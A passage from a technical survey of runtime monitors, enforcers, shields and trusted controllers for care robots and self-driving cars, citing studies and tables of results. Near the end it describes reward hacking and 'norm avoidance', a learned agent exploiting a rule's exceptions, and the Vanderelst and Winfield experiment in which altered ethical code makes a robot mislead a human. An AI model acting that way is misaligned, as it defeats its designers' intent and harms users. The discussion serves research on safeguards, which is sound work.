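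Rules about proportionality depend on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a robot predicts that a user will fall and grips their arm hard enough to bruise it. Whether the grip was proportionate depends on whether the user would have fallen and whether a gentler grip would have been enough. The trace contains neither fact. A simulator like the consequence engine can estimate them, but the verdict is then only as accurate as the simulation. The team could instead set a maximum force, which a monitor can check easily, but a robot that stays below the maximum may still use force when none is needed.

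### By how much a trace satisfies a rule

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, can be used to measure how badly a system violated a rule. This distinguishes a robot that came one centimetre too close to a person from one that ran into them, which a verdict of "violated" does not. The logic's basic statements are comparisons, such as "the distance is at least 0.5 m". From these, a program can calculate the robustness of a trace, a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the rule, negative if it violates the rule, and zero if it is on the boundary.

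| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not p | The robustness of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | The smaller of the two values |
| p or q | The larger of the two values |
| always p | The smallest value of p over the period |
| eventually p | The largest value of p over the period |

Suppose the care robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from the person, and its sensor gives readings of 0.9 m, 0.7 m and 0.45 m. Subtracting 0.5 m from each reading gives margins of 0.4 m, 0.2 m and −0.05 m. The robustness of an "always" rule is its smallest margin, here −0.05 m, so the robot has broken the rule by 5 cm.

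The margin shows whether a sensor is accurate enough to support the verdict. If the measured robustness is −0.05 m and each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the true robustness is between −0.15 m and 0.05 m, so the robot may not have broken the rule. The time between readings adds uncertainty. If readings are 0.2 seconds apart and the distance between person and robot changes at up to 1 m/s, the distance can fall 0.1 m below two equal readings and recover by the second one. A cautious monitor would report "undecided" whenever the margin is smaller than these errors combined.

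Robustness does not measure how long a violation lasts. A robot that comes within 0.45 m for a moment gets the same score as one that stays there for an hour.

The margin by which a system satisfies a rule is also hard to interpret when the rule mixes units. *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic* (Nour and Zaki, 2021) requires a car's acceleration to stay above −7.7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to stay above −9.9 m/s³. A car that reaches −7.0 and −9.5 has margins of 0.7 and 0.4, which can't be compared directly because their units differ. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 9% and 4%, which a program can compare, but this treats a change of 1% of the limit as equally important for both quantities. Ethical rules are harder to handle, since there is no obvious way to weigh half a metre of personal space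 against a minute's delay in calling for help. Facts such as whether a user has consented have no natural margin.

Robustness has a second use in testing, where it can guide a search towards violations.

### What monitors found in recorded traffic

Researchers can run monitors on thousands of vehicles recorded on public roads. Some of the earliest work, by Rizaldi and colleagues, used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Manas and colleagues report that Rizaldi's group formalised several traffic rules in it and verified some of them, including the safe-distance rule. Rizaldi's group also built a checker for that rule and ran it on recorded driving.

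Such a proof can rule out mistakes in calculating the safe distance, but it does not determine how quickly a driver reacts. Esterle and colleagues later found many more violations than this checker had, which they attributed to having included a reaction time. Two monitors can therefore give different results for the same rule even if neither has a programming error.

Esterle and colleagues used the software library Spot to turn their formulas into automata. They then replayed recordings from one merging road in Germany and one in China while a monitor checked each rule at every time step.

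| Measure | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that did not merge in turn | About 1% | More than 2% |
| Share of time without a safe distance to the vehicle ahead | About 8% | About 4% |
| Lane changes without a safe distance to the vehicle behind | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 4 |

The violation rate for lane changes depends on what the researchers divide by. Their formula treats a lane change as a single instant, so violations take up almost none of the total recording time, even though they are common among lane changes. The same issue arises when reporting on a care robot, where "no violation in 10,000 hours" may describe a period with only two falls.

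Yu, Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that can run inside the car (*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, 2024). Each rule consists of a trigger and a judgement, and the monitor evaluates the judgement only when the trigger is true. For example, it checks the distance to the vehicle behind only once the car touches a lane line while moving sideways. The researchers applied six provisions of Chinese traffic law to two sets of drone recordings. One covers 53,761 vehicle paths on congested highways, and the other 30,953 paths of vehicles and pedestrians at four city intersections.

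| Rule | Cases in which the rule applied | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on highways | 18,953 | 18,017 | 95.1% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 15,423 | 84.5% |
| No driving on a lane line for more than 6 seconds | 4,181 | 169 | 4.0% |
| No obstruction when changing lanes | 3,729 | 718 | 19.3% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 1,288 | 9.9% |
| Right of way when turning left | 5,467 | 101 | 1.8% |

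The 95% figure mostly reflects cars driving below their minimum speed, not speeding. The law sets a minimum of 100 km/h for the left lane of a highway with two lanes in each direction, and most cars were slower than their minimum because traffic was congested. One flagged car was travelling at 55.5 km/h and was 19.7 m behind the next vehicle, less than the 50 m the monitor required, so its driver could not have gone much faster without a collision.

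Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably means the formula contains an error. Here the formula follows the wording of the law but has no exception for congestion. The monitor applies the formula correctly, but its verdicts are nearly useless for judging the drivers. In a SLEEC rule, the missing exception would be a defeater.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Nour and Zaki monitored simulated highway traffic, and one of their rules gives a car that is too fast or too slow a fixed time to return to the permitted range. In the preprint, the formula joins the requirements for fast and slow cars with "or". A speeding car is not too slow, so it automatically meets the requirement for slow cars, and vice versa. No trace can therefore violate the formula as printed, and a monitor built from it would never report anything. Replacing "or" with "and" gives the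 intended rule. A team can catch both kinds of error by first running the monitor on a few traces already known to comply with the rule or violate it.

Even a correct formula can give very different results with different parameters. Yu and colleagues use a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, as does *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024). The model calculates a safe gap by assuming that the following driver may speed up before reacting and then brakes gently, while the car ahead brakes hard. The table shows the gap each set of parameters gives when both cars travel at 100 km/h.

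| Work | Reaction time | Assumed braking of the following car | Safe gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 6 m/s² | About 48 m |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.46 s | About 2.1 m/s² | About 156 m |

The researchers chose their parameters so that the shorter gap would be close to a German rule of thumb, under which the distance in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. They use the formula to find recordings in which a dangerous situation develops. Yu and colleagues found that most drivers on the highways they studied did not keep the longer gap, so they used it as one indicator when setting their own threshold for lane changes and did not treat every gap below it as a violation.

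The researchers' thresholds rely heavily on how people drive. The six-second limit for driving on a lane line, for example, comes from the finding that 99% of crossings took no longer. The researchers argue that people will not accept penalties for behaviour that most drivers consider normal. This is a reasonable argument about enforcement, but it makes common behaviour the standard. If most drivers in a region cut in dangerously, a threshold derived from their driving could permit it. The researchers partly guard against this by also considering crash risk and whether other drivers had to brake or swerve.

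Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test road. The monitor detected all three and needed about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation. In one test, the vehicle began to drive on a lane line at 30 seconds, and the monitor reported the violation at 36 seconds, exactly when the time limit expired. The monitor is fast enough for use in a vehicle, but three staged violations are not enough to determine how many false alarms it would raise in months of ordinary driving.

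### Warning before a violation happens

A monitor that reports a violation only as it happens is too late to prevent it. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, distinguishes monitors by the information they use.

| Type of monitor | Information | When it can report an unsafe lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | What has happened so far | When the car crosses the line too close to another vehicle |
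| Decision-based | Also the car's own plan | When the car plans a manoeuvre that would break a rule |
| Prediction-based | Also forecasts of what others will do | When the plan would break a rule if the others behave as forecast |

Forecasts give the car the most time to change its plan, but they make the verdict unstable. If the software first predicts that the car behind will slow down and a moment later predicts that it will speed up, the verdict on the same plan changes from lawful to unlawful although nothing has happened on the road.

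The researchers chose a decision-based monitor in 2022 and a fact-based one in 2024, which fits the aims of the two papers. The 2022 monitor was meant to help the car make better decisions, while the 2024 paper puts more weight on giving regulators a reliable record. A planner can use a warning that turns out to be unnecessary, but a regulator can hardly penalise a car for a lane change that it planned and then abandoned.

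The care robot could use its own plan in the same way. Suppose the user falls at minute 1 and assents to a call, but the robot plans to finish fetching ingredients and call at minute 6. A fact-based monitor reports the violation when the deadline passes at minute 5. A decision-based monitor can report at minute 1 that the plan would break R3', which leaves four minutes for the robot or an enforcer to place the call. The log should keep such warnings separate from actual violations, because otherwise a robot that heeds every warning would appear to break the rule often. Before relying on forecasts, a team would also need to measure how many predicted violations occur when nobody acts on the warning.

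### How many alarms are real

Sensors make errors, and when violations are rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 1 trip in 10,000 contains a violation, and the monitor flags 95% of these trips and 1% of the clean ones. The table shows the expected results for a million trips.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean trips | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
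| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. An operator who investigates each alarm would find about a hundred false ones for every violation and might soon start ignoring the alarms. But only about 1 in 198,000 trips without an alarm contains a violation.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per trip is also hard to achieve. If a car changes lanes ten times on a trip and the monitor flags 1% of lawful lane changes, almost 10% of trips without a violation will produce an alarm.

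Yu and colleagues' thresholds show how difficult it is to limit both false alarms and missed violations. For lane changes, they accepted a false-positive rate of 24%, which meant 160 false alarms and 8 missed violations in their sample. For left turns, they accepted 6%, with 9 false alarms and 42 missed violations. They write that a monitor for regulators should preferably have few false positives, but their lane-change threshold does not fit that aim well. The errors come from using a threshold when drivers react differently to the same gap, so a better camera would not remove them.

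Several measures can raise the share of real alarms:

- **A second sensor.** If two monitors with independent errors both have to report a violation, the false alarms in the example fall from 9,999 to about 100, and the real ones fall from 95 to about 90. Nearly half of all alarms are then real. The benefit is much smaller if the errors have a common cause, such as fog that affects both cameras.
- **Waiting for confirmation.** The monitor can raise an alarm only if several readings in a row indicate a violation. This filters out brief sensor errors but delays the alarm and can hide brief violations.
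- **Using the margin.** The monitor can report "undecided" when the robustness is smaller than the sensor's possible error.
- **Reporting doubt about what the sensors detect.** Manas and colleagues describe methods in which the perception software returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set for an object on the floor contains both "person" and "coat", the monitor can treat the fall as unconfirmed.
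- **Reviewing alarms.** A person or a slower program can check the recording of each flagged trip. At one minute per trip, the 10,094 alarms would take about 168 hours.

The right amount of filtering depends on what happens after an alarm. If the care robot responds to a possible fall by asking "Are you okay?", a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time, so the monitor can be set to a high sensitivity. If each alarm sends an ambulance or suspends a car's licence to operate, the team needs much stronger evidence first.

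These measures do little to reduce the number of violations that the monitor misses, and requiring two sensors to agree increases it. The calculation assumes that the monitor misses 5% of violations whatever the robot does. In practice, the robot and the monitor often rely on the same camera, so the monitor is most likely to miss the violations that the robot causes by failing to detect something. A separate sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive mat or a wearable fall detector, would let the monitor catch some of the falls that the camera misses.

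## Blocking or correcting violations as they arise

An enforcer reads the same events as a monitor and also controls which actions the robot carries out. If the care robot is about to miss its deadline for calling emergency support, an enforcer can place the call, whereas a monitor can only warn and leave the call to the robot.

Enforcers differ in how they can intervene. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier designs before presenting one for self-driving cars. Schneider's enforcers stop a program that violates a policy. Those of Falcone and colleagues hold actions back until they are safe. Those of Ligatti and colleagues suppress dangerous actions or insert other ones.

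R3', the repaired rule about falls, forbids a call for one minute after a responsive user declines help. If the robot tries to call after 20 seconds, an enforcer that can only stop the robot has to shut it down, while one that can delay actions holds the call for the remaining 40 seconds. If a smoke alarm sounds and the robot never tries to call, only an enforcer that can insert actions can satisfy R2.

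### Vetoing an action

The ethical governor that Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons mainly vetoes actions. Dennis and Fisher describe how it intercepts commands from the weapon's decision-making software. If a command involves lethal force, the governor takes these steps:

1. It gathers evidence about the situation and puts it into logical form.
2. It compares the evidence with a list of prohibitions and obligations.
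3. It vetoes the command if the action would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled.
4. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralize the target with the least collateral damage.

The case studies tested only the later steps. Arkin's team assumed that the weapon could tell targets apart accurately in combat, and gave the governor the relevant information in advance.

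Shim and Arkin later built a governor for conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease often affects the facial muscles, so carers miss non-verbal cues and care can suffer. The governor looks for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture. It has no robot command to veto, so it has to produce its own actions.

Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoning often requires a machine to propose actions as well as veto them, and sometimes to ask questions first. Their example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, not interfere again.

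### Ordering the action that a rule requires

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer that issues obligations. Many of their nine rules for the rehabilitation robot impose duties to act.

| Situation | Normal response | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is ready to train | Greet the patient in their language and start | Close the door for privacy, or ask to keep it open if the room is also too warm |
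| The patient agrees to an open door | Greet the patient and start | None |
| The patient refuses an open door and the room is too warm | Close the door and alert the nurse | None |
| The patient is not exercising during training | Show the next exercise after one minute | Encourage the patient, ask for input, or suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| The patient complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourage the patient | Do nothing if the patient prefers silence |
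| Someone asks for the patient's data | Share the data | Refuse and explain why if consent or authorization is missing |
| The patient asks for food between meals | Explain why they cannot eat yet | Give an approved snack and inform the nurse if the patient's glucose is low |
| The patient is not ready for a meal | Remind the patient to eat | Wake a sleeping patient gently, with different responses for REM sleep and a risk of low blood sugar |
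| The patient is ready for a meal | Deliver the meal | Explain the diet to a patient who wants something else, or deliver an approved alternative |

Three of these rules came from the four expert interviews. One expert proposed the rule about tired patients, and another proposed the two rules on the patient's answer about the open door. The interviews therefore revealed gaps, although the team chose the experts for convenience.

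The enforcer works in a loop. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the room is too warm" for a temperature of 26°C or more. When a condition changes, a rule engine evaluates the rules and returns any obligations. Another component translates these into tasks, which the robot's own software carries out before its planned tasks.

This loop produced the expected obligations in all 750 random test cases. Obligations reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and 104 milliseconds at most. The rule engine itself took 1.68 milliseconds on average.

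The team then measured how the delay grows with the size of the rule set, using 110 artificial sets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. The rule engine's time grew roughly with the number of clauses to the power of 2.07, so doubling the clauses about quadruples the time. With about 300 clauses, the engine took less than 300 milliseconds. The largest published set the team found has 39 rules, and an artificial set of about that size took about 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to limit rule sets of realistic size.

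### What the 750 matches establish

The team derived the expected answers from the same reading of the rules that the engine implements, so the tests can reveal programming errors but not mistakes in that reading. The reading matters for the rule about a patient who has stopped exercising. That rule lists three exceptions in order: the patient did too few repetitions, has already received encouragement, or has a physical problem caused by the exercises. SLEEC@run.time considers each exception only if all the earlier ones hold.

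| Patient who has stopped exercising | Response of SLEEC@run.time | Response if the last exception that holds decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did every repetition, no physical problem | Next exercise after one minute | Next exercise after one minute |
| Did too few, already encouraged, physical problem | Suspend the session and alert the nurse | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| Did too few, not yet encouraged, physical problem | Encourage the patient | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |
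| Did every repetition, physical problem | Next exercise after one minute | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

A patient who finishes the exercises in pain gets another exercise, and a test of that case counts this as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot can distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems, so an important protection lies outside the rules the experiment tested.

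In the tests, a program on a small wheeled robot supplied the conditions directly, rather than through the robot's sensors, and recorded the resulting tasks without performing them. The team also ran the enforcer on a humanoid robot, but tested only the rule about a patient who has stopped exercising. This prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest in that rule.

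The 76 milliseconds don't include the time a robot needs to carry out the decision. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a robot must reach a stable state before it can safely change its behaviour. The care robot that needed three minutes to abandon its fetching task would still call too late, however quickly an enforcer issued the command.

### Rules that change while the robot runs

Operators can replace the rules in SLEEC@run.time, for example to suit a new patient, without changing the robot's other software. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that machines should go further and negotiate some ethical choices during operation. They use Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits.

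Autili and colleagues argue that designers cannot settle some ethical questions once for every user and situation. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation rules, but people can reasonably disagree about how much it may disturb wildlife to get better data, and the answer may depend on the season. Autili and colleagues propose specifying in advance how the drone should learn about people's preferences and resolve conflicts between them.

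The proposal is a research agenda without a working system. It would make enforcement harder because an enforcer needs to know what counts as a violation, and hard limits can define that much more clearly than preferences still under negotiation. The team would also have to recheck the rules for conflicts before each change takes effect.

### Computing a shield

A robot can follow every rule now and still move into a position where it will have to break one later. A shield prevents this by blocking any action that could make a violation unavoidable. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the method in 2015.

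Suppose the care robot must never let its battery run flat, because then it couldn't call for help. Its charger is indoors, and someone may shut the garden door while the robot is outside. The model has five states.

| State | Robot's options | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Stay | Dock |
| | Go to the kitchen | Kitchen |
| Kitchen | Return to the charger | Dock |
| | Go to the garden | Garden |
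| Garden | Return to the charger | Dock, or Low if the door is shut |
| | Stay | Low |
| Low (in the garden with little charge) | Return to the charger | Dock, or Flat if the door is shut |
| | Stay | Flat |
| Flat | None | Flat, which violates the rule |

The computation treats this as a game in which the robot chooses an option and the surroundings choose the result. The robot wins if it can avoid Flat forever, whatever the surroundings do. To find the states from which it can win, a program starts with W₀, the set of all states except Flat, and repeatedly applies this rule:

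Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where the robot has an option whose possible results are all in Wᵢ

- **W₀** contains Dock, Kitchen, Garden and Low.
- **W₁** loses Low, because both of its options can lead to Flat.
- **W₂** loses Garden, because both of its options can lead to Low.
- **W₃** is the same as W₂. From Kitchen the robot can return to Dock, and at Dock it can stay, so the computation ends.

The robot can guarantee compliance only from Dock and Kitchen. The shield therefore lets it move between them but stops it from entering the garden, even though the garden is not named in the rule.

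This protects the battery but means that a user who falls in the garden has no robot nearby. The computation also ignores how likely the door is to shut, so the shield blocks the garden even if the door shuts only once a year. If engineers fix the door open and remove the shut door from the model, all four states remain in the set, and the shield intervenes only in Low, where it makes the robot return. But if the door can still shut, the shield will let the robot get stranded.

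A shield can also enforce duties that have deadlines, but the model has to include the time left. In the last minute, the shield allows only the required call. Each detail added to the model multiplies the number of states, which limits how much of a home or a road a shield can take into account.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Some aircraft use software that is too complex to verify. Engineers can pair it with a simple, verified backup controller and a monitor that switches control to the backup when danger approaches. This is called runtime assurance, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to use it. The Simplex architecture introduced the idea earlier for complex software in general, and Sun and colleagues report that researchers and industry have widely adopted Simplex.

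The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the violation. Suppose a care robot must not drive within 0.5 m of a person, and its trusted controller simply brakes. The switch must happen at this distance or earlier:

d = 0.5 + vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², d is 0.95 m. If the person may also walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, they cover another 0.7 m before it stops, and d rises to 1.65 m.

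Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex software. This works well when some simple behaviour is always acceptable. Braking satisfies a rule about distance but does not help a user on the floor. A backup that always called for help would assist that user but would break R3' if a responsive user had just declined. The backup has to become more complex as the rules gain exceptions.

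| Design | What it does | When it intervenes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Vetoes an action or adjusts how the system performs it | When the system proposes an action | Prohibitions and obligations |
| Rule-based enforcer | Orders the action that a rule requires | When the rule's conditions hold | Rules, and a robot that can carry out the obligations |
| Shield | Blocks actions that could make a violation unavoidable | Possibly long before a violation | A model of the robot and its surroundings |
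| Trusted controller | Takes over from the complex software | While it can still prevent a violation | A verified controller and a limit for switching |

### Repairing a car's plan

A self-driving car plans its route several seconds ahead, which gives an enforcer time to correct the plan instead of braking. Sun and colleagues built REDriver, which corrects plans this way in Apollo, an open-source driving system. REDriver sits between the software that plans the route and the software that steers and brakes.

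REDriver combines the plan with Apollo's traffic forecast and calculates the margin by which the result satisfies traffic law, called its robustness. If the margin falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point in the plan where this happens. It then calculates how strongly each quantity, such as speed or position, affects the margin at that point, and changes the one with the greatest effect.

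In one example, a car is 44 m from a stop line, and its plan takes it over the line on a red light after eight seconds. With a threshold of 10, the margin first becomes too small at six seconds, when it is 6.15. Sun and colleagues calculate the correction by dividing the shortfall by the effect of position on the margin:

(10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 m

REDriver moves the car's planned position 7.7 m back at the six-second point, which raises the margin there to 13.85. The rest of the plan is unchanged, so it still ends with the car past the line on red. The correction makes the car slow down sooner, but REDriver will have to intervene again unless Apollo produces a better plan in the next few seconds.

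Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a simulator at three junctions where Apollo often broke Chinese traffic law. They ran each setting 100 times.

| Junction | Compliant runs without REDriver | With the best threshold below 1.0 | With thresholds from 1.0 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 75 to 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 to 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 to 43 |

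At the first two junctions, Apollo often failed because it stopped at a green light when it had room to pass, and REDriver made the car drive on. The improvement there is far too large to be chance. At the T-junction, chance could explain the gain from 45 to 55, especially since the table shows the best result from 13 thresholds. Heavy traffic at that junction sometimes triggered Apollo's own stop command, which overrides the repaired plan.

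On average, REDriver's check took less than 2.5 milliseconds and its corrections moved the planned position by less than a metre. But with a threshold of 1.0 or more, it also corrected many plans that were already lawful, and at the T-junction it changed about half of all plans.

Later results for REDriver are less favourable. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FixDrive*, tested it on a newer version of Apollo, running each of eight scenes 20 times. They compared it with FixDrive, which shows a language model images of a violation and the moments before it and asks for a new driving rule.

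| Scene | Apollo | With REDriver | With a successful FixDrive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns across oncoming traffic on green | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Turns left at a stop sign without giving way | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Enters a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Enters a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Drives too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
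| Approaches a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 100% |

REDriver failed completely in four scenes. In the first, Apollo wrongly predicted that the other car would not get in its way and decided not to yield. REDriver relied on the same prediction, so it could not reverse the decision.

The last column gives results for the FixDrive suggestion that succeeded most often. Across all its suggestions, between 15% and 100% worked, depending on the scene. The researchers tested each suggestion in the same scene that had produced it. Of the seven settings they tried for identifying a near miss, only the one they chose worked in all eight scenes. FixDrive improves the design between trips rather than enforcing rules during them. Each repair takes up to 15 minutes of analysis and costs about $0.08.

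FixDrive writes its rules in a language that drivers can also use. *μDrive* (2024) introduced this language and reported that its rules prevented every violation in scenes where Apollo had complied less than half the time. A rule might slow the car to 30 km/h in a junction when an obstacle is within 20 m. People can read and question such a rule more easily than a series of small changes to a route.

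Another weakness of REDriver is that it starts correcting a plan without knowing whether a lawful one exists. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) address this in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*. Their method first determines whether and how the car can still comply. It combines a solver for logical conditions with a calculation of where the car can physically go. They report successful repairs in simulators and real-world tests.

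### How enforcement fails

**No compliant action remains.** Under the original R2 and R3, a smoke alarm one minute after a user declines help makes a violation inevitable. A governor would have to veto both calling and not calling, while a rule-based enforcer would order the robot to do both. The shield computation would exclude this situation from its set of safe states, and no shield could prevent a violation once the robot was in it. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which rule gives way. Otherwise the choice may depend on an incidental programming detail, such as which order arrives last.

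**An intervention can create a new hazard.** A car that brakes to avoid one collision may cause another with the car behind. At the single-direction junction, raising REDriver's threshold from 0.9 to 1.2 cut compliant runs from 96 to 24, although a higher threshold was supposed to make the car more cautious. If an enforcer makes the care robot drop a pot of boiling water to answer an alarm, the robot may obey R2 but scald the user. Engineers need to test the corrections as thoroughly as the behaviour they replace.

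An enforcer that only blocks actions cannot make a robot fulfil a duty to act, such as calling for help. An enforcer that issues obligations still depends on the robot to carry them out. SLEEC@run.time passes its tasks to the robot's own software, so if that software has crashed, the robot won't call. A trusted controller with its own phone connection could still make the call.

**The enforcer has the wrong information.** Sun and colleagues assume that REDriver receives accurate sensor data, much as Arkin's team assumed that targets were identified accurately. A monitor with bad data raises a false alarm that someone can ignore, but an enforcer acts on the bad data. If the patient's consent record is out of date, for example, an enforcer may stop a robot that would otherwise have correctly given a doctor data the patient has agreed to share.

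### Whether an ethical layer makes misuse easier

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue that the software that makes a robot ethical also makes it easy to build an unethical one. They used two humanoid robots. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct, and the other knew the answer and had an added ethical layer.

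About once a second, the layer predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button or pointing to either button. It gave the human and the robot each a score that rose with their predicted distance from the wrong button. The researchers then changed one line of code that determined how the layer used these scores.

| Version | What it maximizes | If the human heads for the wrong button | If the human heads for the correct button |
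|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the correct button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The negative of the human's score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

The ethical and aggressive versions use the same prediction of what the human will do and the same information about which outcome is good for the human. The competitive version ignores the human's interests and uses its information about the correct button for its own benefit. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the better a robot understands people, the more effectively an unscrupulous maker can use it against them. They still support building ethical robots, but argue that without legislation these robots will increase the risk of misuse.

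One partial reply to the objection is that a dishonest maker does not need an ethical layer, because any robot that works near people has to predict their movements. But a robot can avoid people without knowing what they want. The objection applies more strongly to some enforcers than to others. Someone who deletes a governor's list of prohibitions removes a protection but gains no knowledge of the user. With SLEEC@run.time, however, anyone who can upload new rules can redirect the robot without changing the rest of its software.

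Another reply is that verification can detect tampering. A model checker that examined the aggressive version could return the case in which the robot points a human away from the correct button. This protects users from hackers and careless changes if someone checks the software that is actually running, but a maker who controls both the software and the check can evade it. Vanderelst and Winfield similarly expect determined designers and hackers to get around a requirement that robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before operating, and they conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation.

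The experiment shows how little a person with access to the code has to change. It is much weaker evidence that ethical layers increase harm overall, because the "human" was a robot that always followed the other robot's pointing, and the study did not measure how often anyone would make such a change. A fair estimate of the overall effect would also have to count the harm that ethical layers prevent in robots nobody has tampered with.

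## Applying the rules to learned controllers and language models

The proofs about BDI agents covered programs whose rules people had written, but other robots learn what to do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The policy is often a neural network, which uses a large set of numbers to compute an output from an input such as a camera image. Some robots and software agents instead use a language model, a neural network trained on text, to write their plans.

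Three differences prevent the earlier proofs from carrying over:

- **The network's reasons are not readable as beliefs.** A model checker can look up whether a BDI agent believes humanOnFloor, but a neural network has no entry with that name. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that estimates such a fact from the network's internal numbers, but the estimate may be wrong.
- **The inputs are open-ended.** Three true-or-false beliefs gave the model checker eight cases to search. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and a language model accepts almost any text.
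- **Retraining changes the network.** Further training can alter all of a network's numbers at once, so a proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one.

*Formal Raising* therefore considers it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques. Engineers have three main alternatives, which they can combine.

| Response | What it can show | What it leaves open |
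|---|---|---|
| Train the policy to follow the rules | Violations became rarer in the situations tried | What the policy does in other situations |
| Check the learned policy | In a model of the surroundings, the policy satisfies the rule, often with a stated probability | Whether the model matches reality |
| Surround the policy with a checker | No action that the checker recognizes as a violation goes ahead, provided a compliant action exists | Violations that the checker does not recognize |

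### Training towards the rules

The simplest way to train a policy to follow a rule is to subtract points for each violation. Suppose the care robot earns 10 points for each ingredient it fetches and loses 20 points if it ignores a fall. If responding to a fall takes as long as fetching three ingredients, the robot gains 10 points by ignoring the user. A larger penalty fixes this case, but the designers must find penalties that work for every combination of rewards the robot might encounter.

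Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues pointed out in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) that training with penalties does not guarantee the desired behaviour and requires retraining the policy from scratch after even a small change to the ethical values.

Rewarding compliance causes a different problem, because a robot that earns points for every fall it responds to scores highest in homes where people fall often. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead train agents to minimize penalties for violations, so an agent gains nothing when a duty arises more often. Their case studies cover exceptions, obligations that involve time, and duties that arise when another rule is broken.

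A robot could also learn to exploit a rule's exceptions. Under R1, the robot may postpone a meal-time reminder while the user is busy. If it earns points only for other tasks, it could learn to keep the user busy. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Checking for violations would not detect the problem, because the robot never breaks R1. The designers would have to notice that the exception applies suspiciously often.

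### Checking a learned policy

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) check policies in a Markov decision process, a model that gives the rewards and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state.

Their main example is a drone that carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high winds. The drone moves on a small grid, and each move succeeds with a probability of 70% and otherwise takes it in a different direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the best policy for reward is to take the shortest route. That route passes over a playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid:

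P≥0.75(¬◇playground)

This means that the drone must have a probability of at least 75% of never entering the playground. The check has two steps:

1. A program calculates the policy with the highest expected reward and deletes every other action from the model.
2. Each state now has only one action, so a model checker can calculate the probability that the drone avoids the playground and compare it with the threshold.

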